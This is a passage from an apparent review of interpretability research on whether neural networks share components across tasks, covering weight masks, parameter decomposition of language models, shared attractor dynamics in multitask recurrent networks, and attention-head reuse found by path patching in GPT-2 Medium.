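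With photographs, the networks relied heavily on weights that mattered to only one class. The researchers trained a mask on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, leaving the output layer intact, and then tested all ten. In a small convolutional network, accuracy on the omitted class fell by 40% to 60%, while accuracy on the others changed little. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network, it fell by close to 100% for some omitted classes. These results can be consistent with the earlier finding that clusters of neurons in image classifiers are rarely specific to a class, because a neuron can detect a feature that many classes share even if some of the weights around it matter to only one. Without the airplane weights, the network mistook airplanes for birds and ships, probably because all three tend to have blue backgrounds.

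### How far the small networks generalize

These networks had far more capacity than their tasks required. The feedforward networks for arithmetic had five layers of up to 2,000 neurons, but hidden layers of 400, 400 and 200 were enough for addition and multiplication. Csordás and colleagues found that networks too small for their task share more weights, and the scrambled digits show the same effect. A language model has to fit an enormous number of tasks into its weights, so it probably needs to share them more than a network that only adds.

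The double-addition networks also had separate input neurons for each pair. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text, so two sums in different places automatically pass through the same components. The feedforward network had to learn this kind of reuse. The automatic reuse doesn't extend to calculations in sequence, because each layer has its own weights. A transformer can compute a·b + c·d by using one multiplier at two positions in the same layer. But to compute a·b·c, it needs the first product before it can start the second multiplication, which therefore has to happen in a later layer.

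If weight sharing depends on a task's inputs and outputs, a language model's tasks should share many weights even when they have little else in common, because the model takes in and produces text through the same layers for all of them. This overlap would be weak evidence that the tasks use a common procedure.

### Subnetworks for subroutines

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used masks to look for the parts of a single task. They define structural compositionality as the extent to which a network breaks a task into subroutines and carries out each in its own separable subnetwork. In one of their tasks, the network picks the odd one out of four images. In three of them, one shape is both inside another and touching it. The network could have separate detectors for "inside" and "contact", or it could match images to a template of the combination.

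They trained networks on the combined rule, froze them, and trained a mask on "inside" alone. They used continuous sparsification, which replaces random draws with a smooth value, σ(βsᵢ), for each weight and raises β during training until almost every value is close to 0 or 1. They then tested each subnetwork on images where only "inside" identified the odd one out, and on images where only "contact" did. A separable "inside" subnetwork should do better on the first set, and the rest of the network on the second.

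The experiments covered three visual rules in two image networks, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, and two kinds of grammatical agreement in BERT-Small, a four-layer language model. The subnetworks did significantly better on their own subroutine in all 16 combinations of network, task and subroutine. The results of the removal test, which is stricter, differed significantly from zero in 8 of the 16. For example, in ResNet50 networks trained on "number" and "contact", removing the "contact" subnetwork selectively damaged "contact", but removing the "number" subnetwork had no clear selective effect.

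Masks can find working subnetworks even in untrained networks with random weights, so Lepori and colleagues ran the same procedure on random networks. For three of the six ResNet50 subroutines, the trained networks' results did not differ significantly from those of the random networks. The comparison also slightly favours the trained networks, because the researchers chose the mask settings that made removal most selective on validation data for each trained network, then reused those settings for the random networks without a new search.

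Training BERT-Small on general text before the task made its subnetworks more reliably separable, but pretraining had no such benefit in the image networks. The BERT-Small result gives some support to the idea that language models contain separable parts, though BERT-Small is tiny by current standards.

These results concern specialization, while the double-addition experiment concerns reuse, so they don't contradict each other. Lepori and colleagues correctly point out that Csordás and colleagues never looked for a subnetwork that performs a general "repeat" operation in SCAN, but *Break It Down* doesn't report whether an "inside" detector from one task is also used in another. One could test reuse directly by finding the weights for "twice" using "walk twice" and then checking whether "jump twice" depends on them.

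Researchers who use masks also have to decide in advance what to look for. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023), the experimenter proposes an intermediate variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular, and trains a mask to find the weights that compute it. The method found circuits for two kinds of grammatical agreement in GPT-2 Small and Medium, but it can't reveal a shared procedure that nobody has thought to propose.

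### Skills spread over many neurons

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, asked whether one skill can be extracted from a general network. In their artificial task, a simple skill is determining whether a particular small set of input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Control bits specify which skill to use. When several control bits are on, the network must perform a compound skill, determining whether the total number of ones across all the corresponding input bits is odd or even.

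The training results suggest that networks can reuse simple skills. When the training data included four simple skills and their compound, 27 of 40 networks with two hidden layers learned the compound. When the data contained only the compound, none of 40 did. A natural explanation is that the first layer computes the four simple answers and the second combines them. Mixed training must also help in some other way, because 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer learned the compound from the mixed data, and they had no second layer to combine the answers.

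Michaud and colleagues then trained networks on two families of skills that depended on different input bits. They removed the neurons that mattered least to one family's compound skill, trained the network a little more on that skill, and checked whether the other family's compound skill had survived. It often partly survived, and some neurons were important to both families. Even with the same tasks, the overlap between the skills depended heavily on the random starting weights, and in some networks pruning separated the skills cleanly.

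Further training could also remove the entanglement. The researchers trained a network further on one compound skill with a group lasso penalty, which sums the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors and so pushes all of a neuron's weights towards zero together. Afterwards, they could prune more neurons without losing that skill, and they could not recover the other skill at any level of pruning. The skill they kept evidently did not depend on the spread-out arrangement that ordinary training had produced.

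For a realistic case, Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to keep only its ability to predict Python code. Removing the components with the lowest estimated importance for Python worked better at first than removing random ones, but after further training the two versions performed about equally well. With half the MLP neurons and 20% of the residual stream's dimensions removed, the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301, compared with about 1.3 for the original. They conclude that the model's Python features don't appear to be in a separate set of "Python neurons".

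The evidence for that conclusion is stronger for neurons than for the residual stream. The importance scores were quick estimates, and the logarithms of estimated and true importance had a correlation of 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for residual dimensions, so choosing residual dimensions by score is almost the same as choosing them at random. The extra training may also have restored some of what pruning removed.

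They connect this to the question of whether a general model's ability comes from many task-specific circuits or from one unified algorithm. If it comes from many circuits, it should be possible to transfer a few of them into a small, competent specialist. If it comes from one algorithm, a specialist as strong as the general system might be much harder to make. Skills that are spread out and entangled are compatible with both possibilities.

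### Splitting weights into components

A mask can keep or remove a weight, but one weight may belong to several mechanisms. Take the matrix [[3,1],[1,3]] from the clustering example, with inputs a and b. It is the sum of two simpler matrices:

[[3,1],[1,3]] = 2·[[1,1],[1,1]] + [[1,−1],[−1,1]]

Suppose four weights implement two components, one that responds only to the sum of inputs a and b, and one that responds only to their difference, a − b. If one task always supplies equal inputs and another always supplies opposite ones (b = −a), each task uses only one component. But each task needs all four weights to get its exact outputs, so the masks marking the weights each task needs would be identical, with a Jaccard index of 1, even though the tasks share no component.

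Parameter decomposition tries to find such components automatically. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a version that looks for the shortest description of the components a network uses on each input. The components have to add up to the original weights, and the few most important ones for an input have to reproduce the network's output on their own. A penalty on the total rank of the active components keeps them simple (a matrix's rank is the number of independent directions it responds to). This method needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings for anything but toy networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made it more scalable and better at recovering known mechanisms.

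Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a whole language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output.
2. Train a second network to predict the importance g of each subcomponent at each token, from 0 to 1.
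3. Multiply each subcomponent by some number between g and 1, and require the model's output to stay the same. Important subcomponents stay in place, while unimportant ones can take any strength. Some of these numbers are random, and an adversarial search picks others to do as much damage as possible.
4. Penalise the total importance, so that each token uses few subcomponents, and add a further penalty that grows slightly faster than a subcomponent's frequency of use.

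The last penalty somewhat favors splitting a shared mechanism into task-specific copies, because the penalty for a subcomponent that is fully important on 2,000 tokens is about 10% larger than the combined penalty for two that are each important on 1,000. Step 3 counteracts this, because if the copies pointed in nearly the same direction, switching the supposedly unimportant ones back on would distort the output. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, which imitate MLP blocks using a dictionary of sparse features, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary.

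In the main decomposition, the model used 9,972 subcomponents in total but only 205 at a typical token, about 2%. In the attention layer studied most closely, no query or key subcomponent was confined to a single head. One pair, active on nearly every token, directed attention towards recent tokens in several heads. Comparing heads would therefore miss some of the model's real divisions.

### Components that two inputs share

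In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) measured the sharing of mechanisms between specific inputs. Their version decomposes only the mechanisms that chosen inputs use and leaves the rest of each weight matrix in one catch-all component. They applied it to the same four-layer model with two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd".

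The joint decomposition had 77 subcomponents, and 69 of them closely matched ones from separate decompositions of the two prompts. Of these, 18 matched only the numpy decomposition, 19 only the pandas one and 32 both, for a Jaccard index of 0.46. So even two nearly identical prompts each used many subcomponents that the other did not. In a larger, 12-layer model, swapping the output directions of two pairs of prompt-specific subcomponents made the model complete numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", and barely changed its predictions on most other text.

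A shared subcomponent is better evidence of reuse than a shared attention head, because a subcomponent can only read one direction and write another. If it matters to both prompts, it usually performs the same small operation in both. But Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs in some decompositions that a single subcomponent took part in two unrelated computations, one when its input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

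Vigouroux and Sharkey also extracted the 1,638 subcomponents that the four-layer model uses for CSS, the language for styling web pages. A model built from these alone behaved much like the original on CSS and failed on other languages. Many of the 1,638 were also active outside CSS, so the researchers could not delete them all without harming the model on other text. Others were surprisingly specific, such as one that was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, which resembles the case of the network that learned addition twice. Indentation in the two languages may be less similar than it looks, since different things follow it, and Vigouroux and Sharkey suspect that such subcomponents also encode some information about whether the text is CSS.

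The value of these counts depends on how accurate and unique the decompositions are. When Bushnaq and colleagues scaled each subcomponent by its estimated importance, the four-layer model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.99, about the same loss the original model had after 9% of its training. A short adversarial search over the unimportant subcomponents changed the output moderately, and a search eight times as long changed it so much that it no longer resembled the original. Vigouroux and Sharkey add that if a network performs one task in several redundant ways, a decomposition may find only some of them, which is also a weakness of masks.

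Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, stress that a weight matrix can generally be decomposed in many ways, and two tasks could share a component in one decomposition but not in another. Their method narrows the choice by tying each component to a feature in the model's activity. They compared it with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues on single matrices from larger models, using a test in which a language model must pick out the one example that doesn't belong with the others from a component. On Gemma-2-2B, their components scored 0.62 and the earlier method's scored 0.20, which is chance. Pairs of the earlier method's components also tended to be active on many of the same tokens, with an average Jaccard index of 0.44, against 0.03 for the new method. The counts of shared components in the four-layer model came from the earlier method, which has so far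 worked poorly on larger models, so they may not carry over to those models.

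## Shared dynamics in recurrent networks trained on many tasks

Weight masks and decompositions define a network's parts as pieces of its weights. But a recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step, so its parts can also be patterns in how its activity changes over time. Neuroscientists have studied these patterns closely because it is far easier to train a network on many laboratory tasks than to train an animal on them. Yang and colleagues found in 2019 that a network trained on 20 tasks develops groups of units that it uses for several tasks. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024), Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo worked out what such groups compute.

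### Twenty tasks in one network

Yang and colleagues' main networks had 256 recurrent units. In the simplest task, Go, the network receives a stimulus at some angle on a circle and must respond in that direction. In Anti, it must respond in the opposite direction. Delayed versions require it to remember the stimulus and wait before responding. Other tasks require it to choose the stronger of two stimuli, or to judge whether two successive stimuli match. Stimuli come in two modalities, comparable to motion and colour, and some tasks require the network to ignore one of them. Each task has its own rule input, which stays on throughout the trial to indicate the task. Training mixed the tasks at random.

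To measure how much each unit contributed to each task, the researchers ran the network without noise on many stimuli. They calculated each unit's task variance, which is the variance of its activity across stimuli, averaged over time. If a unit's activity is 0, 1, 0 and 1 for four stimuli, its variance is 0.25. If its activity is 0.5 for all four, its variance is zero. The measure therefore leaves out units whose activity depends only on which task the network is performing.

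They then grouped units with similar task variances across the 20 tasks, which gave about 15 clusters in an example network. The clusters tended to match computations rather than single tasks. For example, one cluster specialised in the Anti tasks, and two others each specialised in decisions about one modality.

For a pair of tasks A and B, the researchers compared a unit's task variances, TV(A) and TV(B), with the ratio

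(TV(A) − TV(B)) / (TV(A) + TV(B))

This ratio is 1 for a unit that varies only in task A, −1 for one that varies only in task B, and 0 for one that varies equally in both. For two decision tasks that differ only in which modality the network must ignore, most units fell into three groups, with ratios near 1, −1 and 0. Silencing the group specific to either task made the network fail at that task but not at the other decision tasks. Silencing the group shared by both impaired all the decision tasks. The two task-specific groups are thus doubly dissociated, and the shared group appears to compute the decision in all the decision tasks.

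### When clusters appear

The number of clusters depends on how the network is built. Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different designs, and those that learned all the tasks had between 2 and 30 clusters, the full range that the method allowed. The activation function, which turns a unit's total input into its activity, mattered most. Over 80% of the networks that used softplus or ReLU, which never give negative values and have no upper limit, had more than five clusters. About 80% of the networks that used tanh (values between −1 and 1) or rectified tanh (values between 0 and 1) had only two.

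The researchers had no explanation for this difference, and the comparison has a confound. No plain recurrent network with tanh or rectified tanh learned all 20 tasks, so every successful network with either activation function had gates that control how quickly each unit changes.

The order of training also affects how tasks share units. When networks learned tasks one after another, with a penalty on changing weights that earlier tasks needed, the private groups largely disappeared and most units contributed about equally to the two decision tasks with an ignored modality.

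### Combining the rules of other tasks

If tasks share parts, it might be possible to specify one task by combining the rule inputs of others. Delayed Go differs from Go in requiring memory, so Anti plus that difference should give Delayed Anti:

Delayed Anti ≈ Anti + Delayed Go − Go

Yang and colleagues set the rule inputs for Anti and Delayed Go to 1 and the Go input to −1. The networks performed Delayed Anti well with this combination, but failed at it with Anti alone or with Anti plus Delayed Go. A similar combination worked for a delayed decision task, but not for the matching tasks, where the researchers tried to build "respond if the directions match" from three related rules.

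The networks had already learned Delayed Anti with its own rule input, so the combination may work because it resembles that input. The result shows that training arranged some of the rules in a regular way, but not that the networks could have performed a task they had not been trained on.

### Fixed points and attractors

Driscoll and colleagues simplified the stimuli and kept 15 tasks. Their main networks follow the equation

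τ dh/dt = −h + σ(W_rec h + W_in u + b + ξ)

Here h is the network's state, a list of all its units' activities, and u is the list of inputs. W_rec holds the weights between units and W_in the weights from the inputs, b is a constant for each unit, and ξ is noise. The activation function is softplus, σ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), and τ sets how fast the state changes. The output is W_out h + b_out, a weighted sum of the activities plus a constant. In the simulations, each new state is 80% of the old state plus 20% of σ(…).

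A fixed point is a state where the terms −h and σ(…) cancel, so the network stays there. If σ(…) is always 3 for some unit, an activity of 5 falls to 4.6, then 4.28, and gradually approaches 3. This fixed point is stable, or an attractor, because nearby states move towards it. At an unstable fixed point, a small push sends the state away, like a ball balanced on a ridge. Unstable points are useful for decisions because they separate the states that lead to one choice from those that lead to another.

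A ring attractor is a circle of fixed points. A state near the ring moves onto it and then stays in place, so its position on the ring can store an angle.

Changing the inputs changes the fixed points. In these tasks, the inputs are constant within each period of a trial, apart from noise, so each period has its own fixed points. Driscoll and colleagues define a dynamical motif as the dynamics around a set of fixed points that carry out a particular computation.

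### One ring for several memories

In MemoryPro, the network receives a stimulus, remembers its direction after it disappears and then responds in that direction. In a network trained on this task alone, a stimulus at 90° has the following effects:

1. Before the stimulus, the state settles at a fixed point in the middle of a ring.
2. The stimulus pushes the state outwards, towards a fixed point for 90°. This movement is in directions that the output weights ignore, so the network does not respond yet.
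3. When the stimulus disappears, the state moves onto the ring and stays at the place for 90°.
4. When the fixation input turns off, the ring rotates into directions that the output weights read, and the network responds at 90°.

MemoryAnti uses the same stimuli as MemoryPro but requires the opposite response. In a network trained on both tasks, the rule input changes where the stimulus moves its state. Both tasks then use the same ring to remember the planned response. The position on the ring depends on the response direction, so a 90° stimulus in MemoryAnti leads to the same region as a 270° stimulus in MemoryPro.

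Two rings could look alike and still be separate structures, so Driscoll and colleagues tracked the fixed points while gradually changing one task's inputs into the other's:

u(α) = (1 − α)u₁ + αu₂

They raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and found the fixed points at each step. At α = 0.25, for example, the network receives one task's rule input at 75% strength and the other's at 25%. If the relevant fixed point moved smoothly and its stability didn't change, they counted it as the same fixed point in both tasks. A sudden jump or a change in stability is a bifurcation, in which case they counted the motifs as distinct.

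The ring persisted all the way from MemoryAnti to MemoryPro, and from the memory period to the response period. Two tasks that involve sorting directions into categories shared an unstable fixed point that pushes the state away from the category boundary. By contrast, the relevant fixed point jumped between DelayAnti, which requires a delayed response opposite the stimulus, and ReactPro, which requires an immediate response towards it.

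Finding a smooth transition between two structures is more informative than finding a bifurcation. As Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge, a bifurcation along a straight path between two inputs doesn't rule out a smooth transition along another path. A smooth path does connect the two structures, but it involves mixed inputs that the network never received in training, so evidence from lesions and learning also helps.

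### Lesions in the 15-task networks

For networks trained on all 15 tasks, Driscoll and colleagues computed task variance separately for each period of each task. Periods with similar requirements used similar units. For example, responses from memory relied on one cluster of units and immediate responses on another. This pattern was similar across 48 network designs and much weaker in untrained networks, so it does not come from the inputs or the design alone. However, immediate Anti responses formed their own cluster of periods, as did each of two tasks that require comparing exact directions.

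In one 128-unit network, silencing the cluster for delayed responses impaired only tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the fixed points during the stimulus period barely changed, but the ring no longer rotated properly into the directions that affect the output. Silencing the Anti cluster disrupted MemoryAnti and left MemoryPro's fixed points almost unchanged.

These lesions come close to testing for a shared procedure, since they impair the tasks that use a computation and spare the others. They also show which step fails, which an accuracy score can't do. However, the cluster boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. Driscoll and colleagues had to combine neighbouring clusters for the two memory lesions, and they consider the link between clusters and motifs unfinished.

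### Learning a new task with one new input

If motifs are reusable, a network that already has the right ones should learn a new task quickly. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on every task except MemoryAnti, froze their weights, and then trained only the weights from a new rule input, one for each unit. The networks still learned MemoryAnti, although in a network with 256 units this means training only 256 weights and leaving all 65,536 recurrent weights fixed.

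The benefit of earlier training depended on which tasks it included. Networks previously trained only on DelayAnti and MemoryPro learned the new task about as fast and as well as those trained on all 14 other tasks. DelayAnti provides the reversal of direction that the new task needs, and MemoryPro provides the memory. Networks previously trained on DelayPro and MemoryPro, which involve no reversal, learned much more slowly and less reliably. Those that succeeded developed a new motif for the reversal but reused the existing memory ring. Networks without any earlier training learned slowly or failed.

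Across the full set, tasks with unusual motifs gained least from this method. Networks did worse on the two tasks that compare exact directions than when the whole network could change, although immediate Anti responses were easy to learn either way. These experiments test reuse more directly than the combined rule inputs do, because MemoryAnti was new to the networks. However, the recurrent weights were fixed, so the network had to reuse existing machinery or produce new behaviour without changing them. The results therefore don't show how much reuse there would be if every weight could change.

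### Sharing in networks with room to spare

Networks still shared motifs when Driscoll and colleagues made them nearly ten times as large and removed the noise, which gave them far more capacity than the tasks needed. The result surprised the researchers. A lack of room for separate copies therefore can't explain the sharing, although other pressures could still favour economical solutions. For example, the usual training procedure penalised high activity and large weights.

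Networks of every design tested shared dynamics across tasks, but whether this sharing appeared as clusters of units depended on the activation function. Networks with non-negative activations had clusters that lined up with individual units. Tanh networks had similar groupings of task periods, but each motif was spread over mixtures of units.

Driscoll and colleagues explain this by the need to keep motifs from interfering with one another, which favours activity in orthogonal directions. Two patterns are orthogonal if their unit-by-unit products add up to zero. The patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal even though both use both units, but this is possible only because one value is negative. When no values are negative, no product can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every product is zero, and no unit is active in both patterns. Softplus never reaches exactly zero, so the separation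 is approximate.

The same computation can therefore serve several tasks without belonging to a separable group of neurons. As with Saha and colleagues' double dissociations, the parts may be mixtures of units, so removing neurons one cluster at a time could miss reuse entirely in some networks. Rectified tanh doesn't quite fit the link between non-negative activation functions and clustering, because it is non-negative but gave few clusters in Yang and colleagues' gated networks. Driscoll and colleagues also simplified the inputs and used a different clustering method, so their results are not directly comparable with Yang and colleagues' results.

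### Why training reuses attractors

Turner and Barak (2023), in *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs*, used simpler tasks to study why networks share dynamics. In each task, the network receives pulses of varying size and, between pulses, has to do something such as hold one of two values or produce a rhythm. They trained networks on pairs of tasks with separate inputs and outputs for each task, as in the networks that learned addition twice.

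They found that sharing depended on whether training constrained the idle task's output. When it didn't, the two tasks used the same attractor or neighbouring ones, and in nearly all networks a linear classifier could not separate the two tasks' activity. When the idle output had to be zero, the tasks used separate attractors. This makes sense because a single state can't produce 1 on output A and 0 on output B in one task and the reverse in the other.

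They explain this by the order in which attractors form. At first, the network has one stable state, with no activity. Training creates a new attractor to reduce the error, and inputs from both tasks then lead into it. If both outputs can be read from that attractor, the remaining error is small and does little to drive the formation of another. They confirmed this sequence by following small networks through training. For sets of two to six memory tasks, the number of unstable directions around the resting state grew with the number of tasks when training required idle outputs to be zero, but stayed at one when it placed no constraint on them.

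Turner and Barak call this tendency a simplicity bias, and it doesn't always hold. When they retrained a network that already had separate attractors, ignoring its idle outputs, the attractors stayed separate, so training apparently doesn't merge two working mechanisms just because one would be enough.

Attractors are not the only possible solution either. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 ordinary networks to add up one stream of inputs while ignoring another. All 40 used lines of fixed points to store the running total. Qian and Pehlevan then trained more networks, penalizing activity that helped predict the activity of an ordinary network. These networks also learned the task, but stored the total in oscillating activity. The same approach gave alternatives to fixed-point memory in two other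 tasks, and some of these networks did better in difficult or unfamiliar conditions. Each network learned only one task, so the experiments don't show whether such dynamics would also be shared across tasks.

### Newer tests of reuse

Tracking fixed points takes a separate analysis for each pair of tasks. Hazelden (2026), in *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator*, instead calculates how a small disturbance at one moment would affect the network's state at every later moment. If J_t is the matrix that carries a small change from step t to step t + 1, the effect of a disturbance at step s on the state at step t is

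P = J_(t−1) J_(t−2) … J_s

Two tasks are similar by this measure if disturbances spread through the network in similar ways. Activity alone can't show whether they do. Suppose x becomes 0.5x + cy at each step and y becomes 0.5y. If y starts at zero, it stays at zero and x halves at each step whatever c is, so the connection from y to x affects the activity only if something disturbs y.

Hazelden applied the method to a 256-unit network trained on Driscoll and colleagues' 15 tasks and checked the results against the known motifs. The score was the probability that a pair sharing a motif would rank as more similar than a pair that didn't, so chance is 0.5. The new measure scored 0.920, compared with 0.852 for the similarity of the activity and 0.941 for task variance. It therefore supports the earlier map of shared motifs but doesn't improve on task variance, which is a simpler method. Much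 of its score comes from the timing of the task periods, since shuffling the motif labels within each type of period still gave 0.812. The grouping of tasks also varied between networks.

Other recent networks share some parts across tasks and keep others separate. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) used rewards to train 20 networks on five tasks that involve choosing between goods. In every task, one main direction of activity represented the value of the chosen option and another represented the choice itself. The networks used a third direction, also to represent the choice, only when there were three options. Each network also had a slight bias in its attitude to risk, which was consistent across tasks. This consistency is good evidence for a common mechanism, because the bias is arbitrary and separately learned mechanisms would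 probably have different biases.

In *Learning Options for Compositional Motor Control with Adapter Banks* (2026), a network that received a rule input for each of five compound movement tasks had similar dynamics across every pair of tasks, with an average distance of 0.12, where lower means more similar. Its activity also occupied nearly the same directions in each task. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) found a comparable result in recurrent networks trained on classification tasks, which represented the variables behind all the tasks on one shared sheet of attractor states.

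Researchers can also take learned parts out of a network and connect them in new ways. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) extracted the parts of a network that performed addition, multiplication and squaring, then combined them without retraining to compute a new function in two ways, as a(a + b) and as a² + ab. The parts can therefore work outside their original tasks. However, the researchers specified each pathway and converted each part's output into a form that the next part could accept, so the network didn't have to do this routing itself. Csordás and colleagues think this step is difficult for standard networks.

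Most of these experiments use tasks that researchers built from a few common steps, such as remembering a direction or reversing it. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that this structure causes the modular motifs. The shared parts, such as a ring that stores an angle, are also small and much simpler than the general search procedure we would expect from arguments about compression. A network could reuse many of these parts without having such a procedure.

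Brains may reuse parts in a similar way. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons in monkeys that switched between three related tasks. They found that a classifier trained to read a stimulus's colour category from prefrontal activity in one task also worked in another. In the other recorded regions, the representation of colour was more specific to each task, while the representation of the monkey's response was shared across tasks.

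## Attention heads that serve more than one task in language models

In transformers, which have different weights in each layer, researchers looking for reusable parts have mostly studied attention heads.

At each position in the text, a head determines where to copy information from by computing a query vector and comparing it with the key vectors of that position and all earlier ones. The better a position's key matches the query, the more attention weight that position gets. The value vectors hold the information to be copied. The head sums them, weighted by attention, and writes the result to the residual stream.

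### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If "violet lamp" appears early on and "violet" appears again later, the head makes "lamp" more likely to come next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how two heads in different layers do this:

1. The earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "lamp" now contains the information that "violet" came before it.
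2. At the second "violet", the induction head's query matches the keys of positions that follow "violet". It attends to "lamp" and raises its probability.

Because the procedure works for any pair of tokens, Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens, where learned knowledge of particular words could not help.

In a model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that met this definition did more than copy. When a text contained the same sentence in English, French and German, one head attended to the earlier word that matched the next word of the translation. Another head worked on lines such as "July lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type, compared with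 about 25% if it had spread its attention evenly.

Olsson and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may represent a word and its translation similarly, so that a head can match and copy them as it would identical words. The head would then be using the same mechanism for copying and translation, but the heads they describe are selected examples. Ablations show that in small models without MLP blocks, induction heads produce nearly all of the improvement in prediction over the course of a text. The evidence for large models is mainly correlational.

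### Path patching

Activation patching measures a head's total effect on the answer, including effects that pass through later heads. Path patching isolates the effect of one head on another. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) used path patching to compare two tasks.

The method needs two prompts with different answers. Prompt A could be "Matthew and Robert had fun. Robert gave a ring to", which calls for "Matthew". In prompt B, Matthew gives the ring, so the answer is "Robert". To measure how a sender head affects a receiver head, the experimenter does the following:

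1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activity of every component.
2. Run prompt B again with the sender's output from prompt A. Keep the other heads at their stored values for B, but let the receiver recompute its activity from the changed input.
3. Run prompt B once more, inserting only the receiver's new activity, and measure the change in the logit difference between the two names. (A logit is a model's score for a token before it converts the scores to probabilities.)

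The receiver can also be the model's output, and the result is then the sender's direct effect on the answer. Merullo and colleagues first used the output as the receiver to find the heads with the largest direct effects, then made those heads the receivers and worked backwards. They let the MLP blocks recompute throughout, so a path between two heads can run through them, and the resulting circuits contain only heads.

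### Two tasks in GPT-2 Medium

Indirect object identification is the task of completing a sentence with the name of its indirect object. Other researchers had already found a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small, and Merullo and colleagues found the same kind of circuit in GPT-2 Medium. That model has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, and it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in all their examples.

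Each prompt in the Colored Objects task begins with a solved example. It might then list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to control what later heads copy:

| Step | Indirect object | Colored Objects |
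|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated word | Duplicate-token and induction heads match the second "Robert" to the first | Mostly the same heads match the second "pencil" to the first |
| Direct the copying | Three inhibition heads reduce later attention to "Robert" | Three content-gatherer heads carry information about the pencil to the final position |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads attend to "Matthew" and raise its logit | Mostly the same heads attend to the colours and raise their logits |
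| Lower a wrong answer | One negative mover head lowers the logit of "Robert" | The same head has little effect |

The tasks differ mainly in the second step, where the repeated word marks what to avoid in the first task and what to look up in Colored Objects. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy on Colored Objects fell to 35%, which is close to guessing. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

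The overlap was measured among the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. Of the 32 heads that mattered to at least one task, 25 (78%) mattered to both. The three inhibition heads and the negative mover head mattered only to the indirect-object task, and the three content gatherers only to Colored Objects, so the two sets had 29 and 28 heads. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about 2.1 heads on average (29 × 28/384).

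For a stricter baseline, Merullo and colleagues also examined how the model completes a date range with a plausible end year and how it names a country's capital. Of the 18 components in the end-year circuit, four also belonged to the Colored Objects circuit and three to the indirect-object circuit. The capitals circuit had 16 components, and four, all mover heads, also belonged to both of the original circuits. The overlaps were therefore 17% to 25% of the end-year or capitals circuit, whereas 25 of the 28 components in one original circuit (89%) also belonged to the other. The comparison isn't exact, because the end-year and capitals circuits include MLP blocks. Circuits for unrelated tasks can still have a common core, and Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to every task circuit they compared in Llama-3.2-3B.

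### Changing four heads

The inhibition heads were active during Colored Objects, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if the link between inhibition and copying is reusable, a better signal should make it work here too. They forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention evenly between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head gave 78.1%.

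The higher accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers used the correct answer to decide which colours the heads should attend to. The negative mover head also lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so it would raise accuracy even if it had no connection to the rest of the circuit.

After the change to the inhibition heads, the mover heads' attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Inhibition heads have the same effect on mover heads in the name task. The connection between the two kinds of head therefore works for both names and colours, although the model doesn't normally use it well for colours.

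Merullo and colleagues speculate that the model can't use the inhibition heads because the information they need arrives too late. The content gatherer heads are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the inhibition heads may run before the model has identified which object the question is about. A transformer can't send information back to an earlier layer, which limits how freely it can combine its existing parts.

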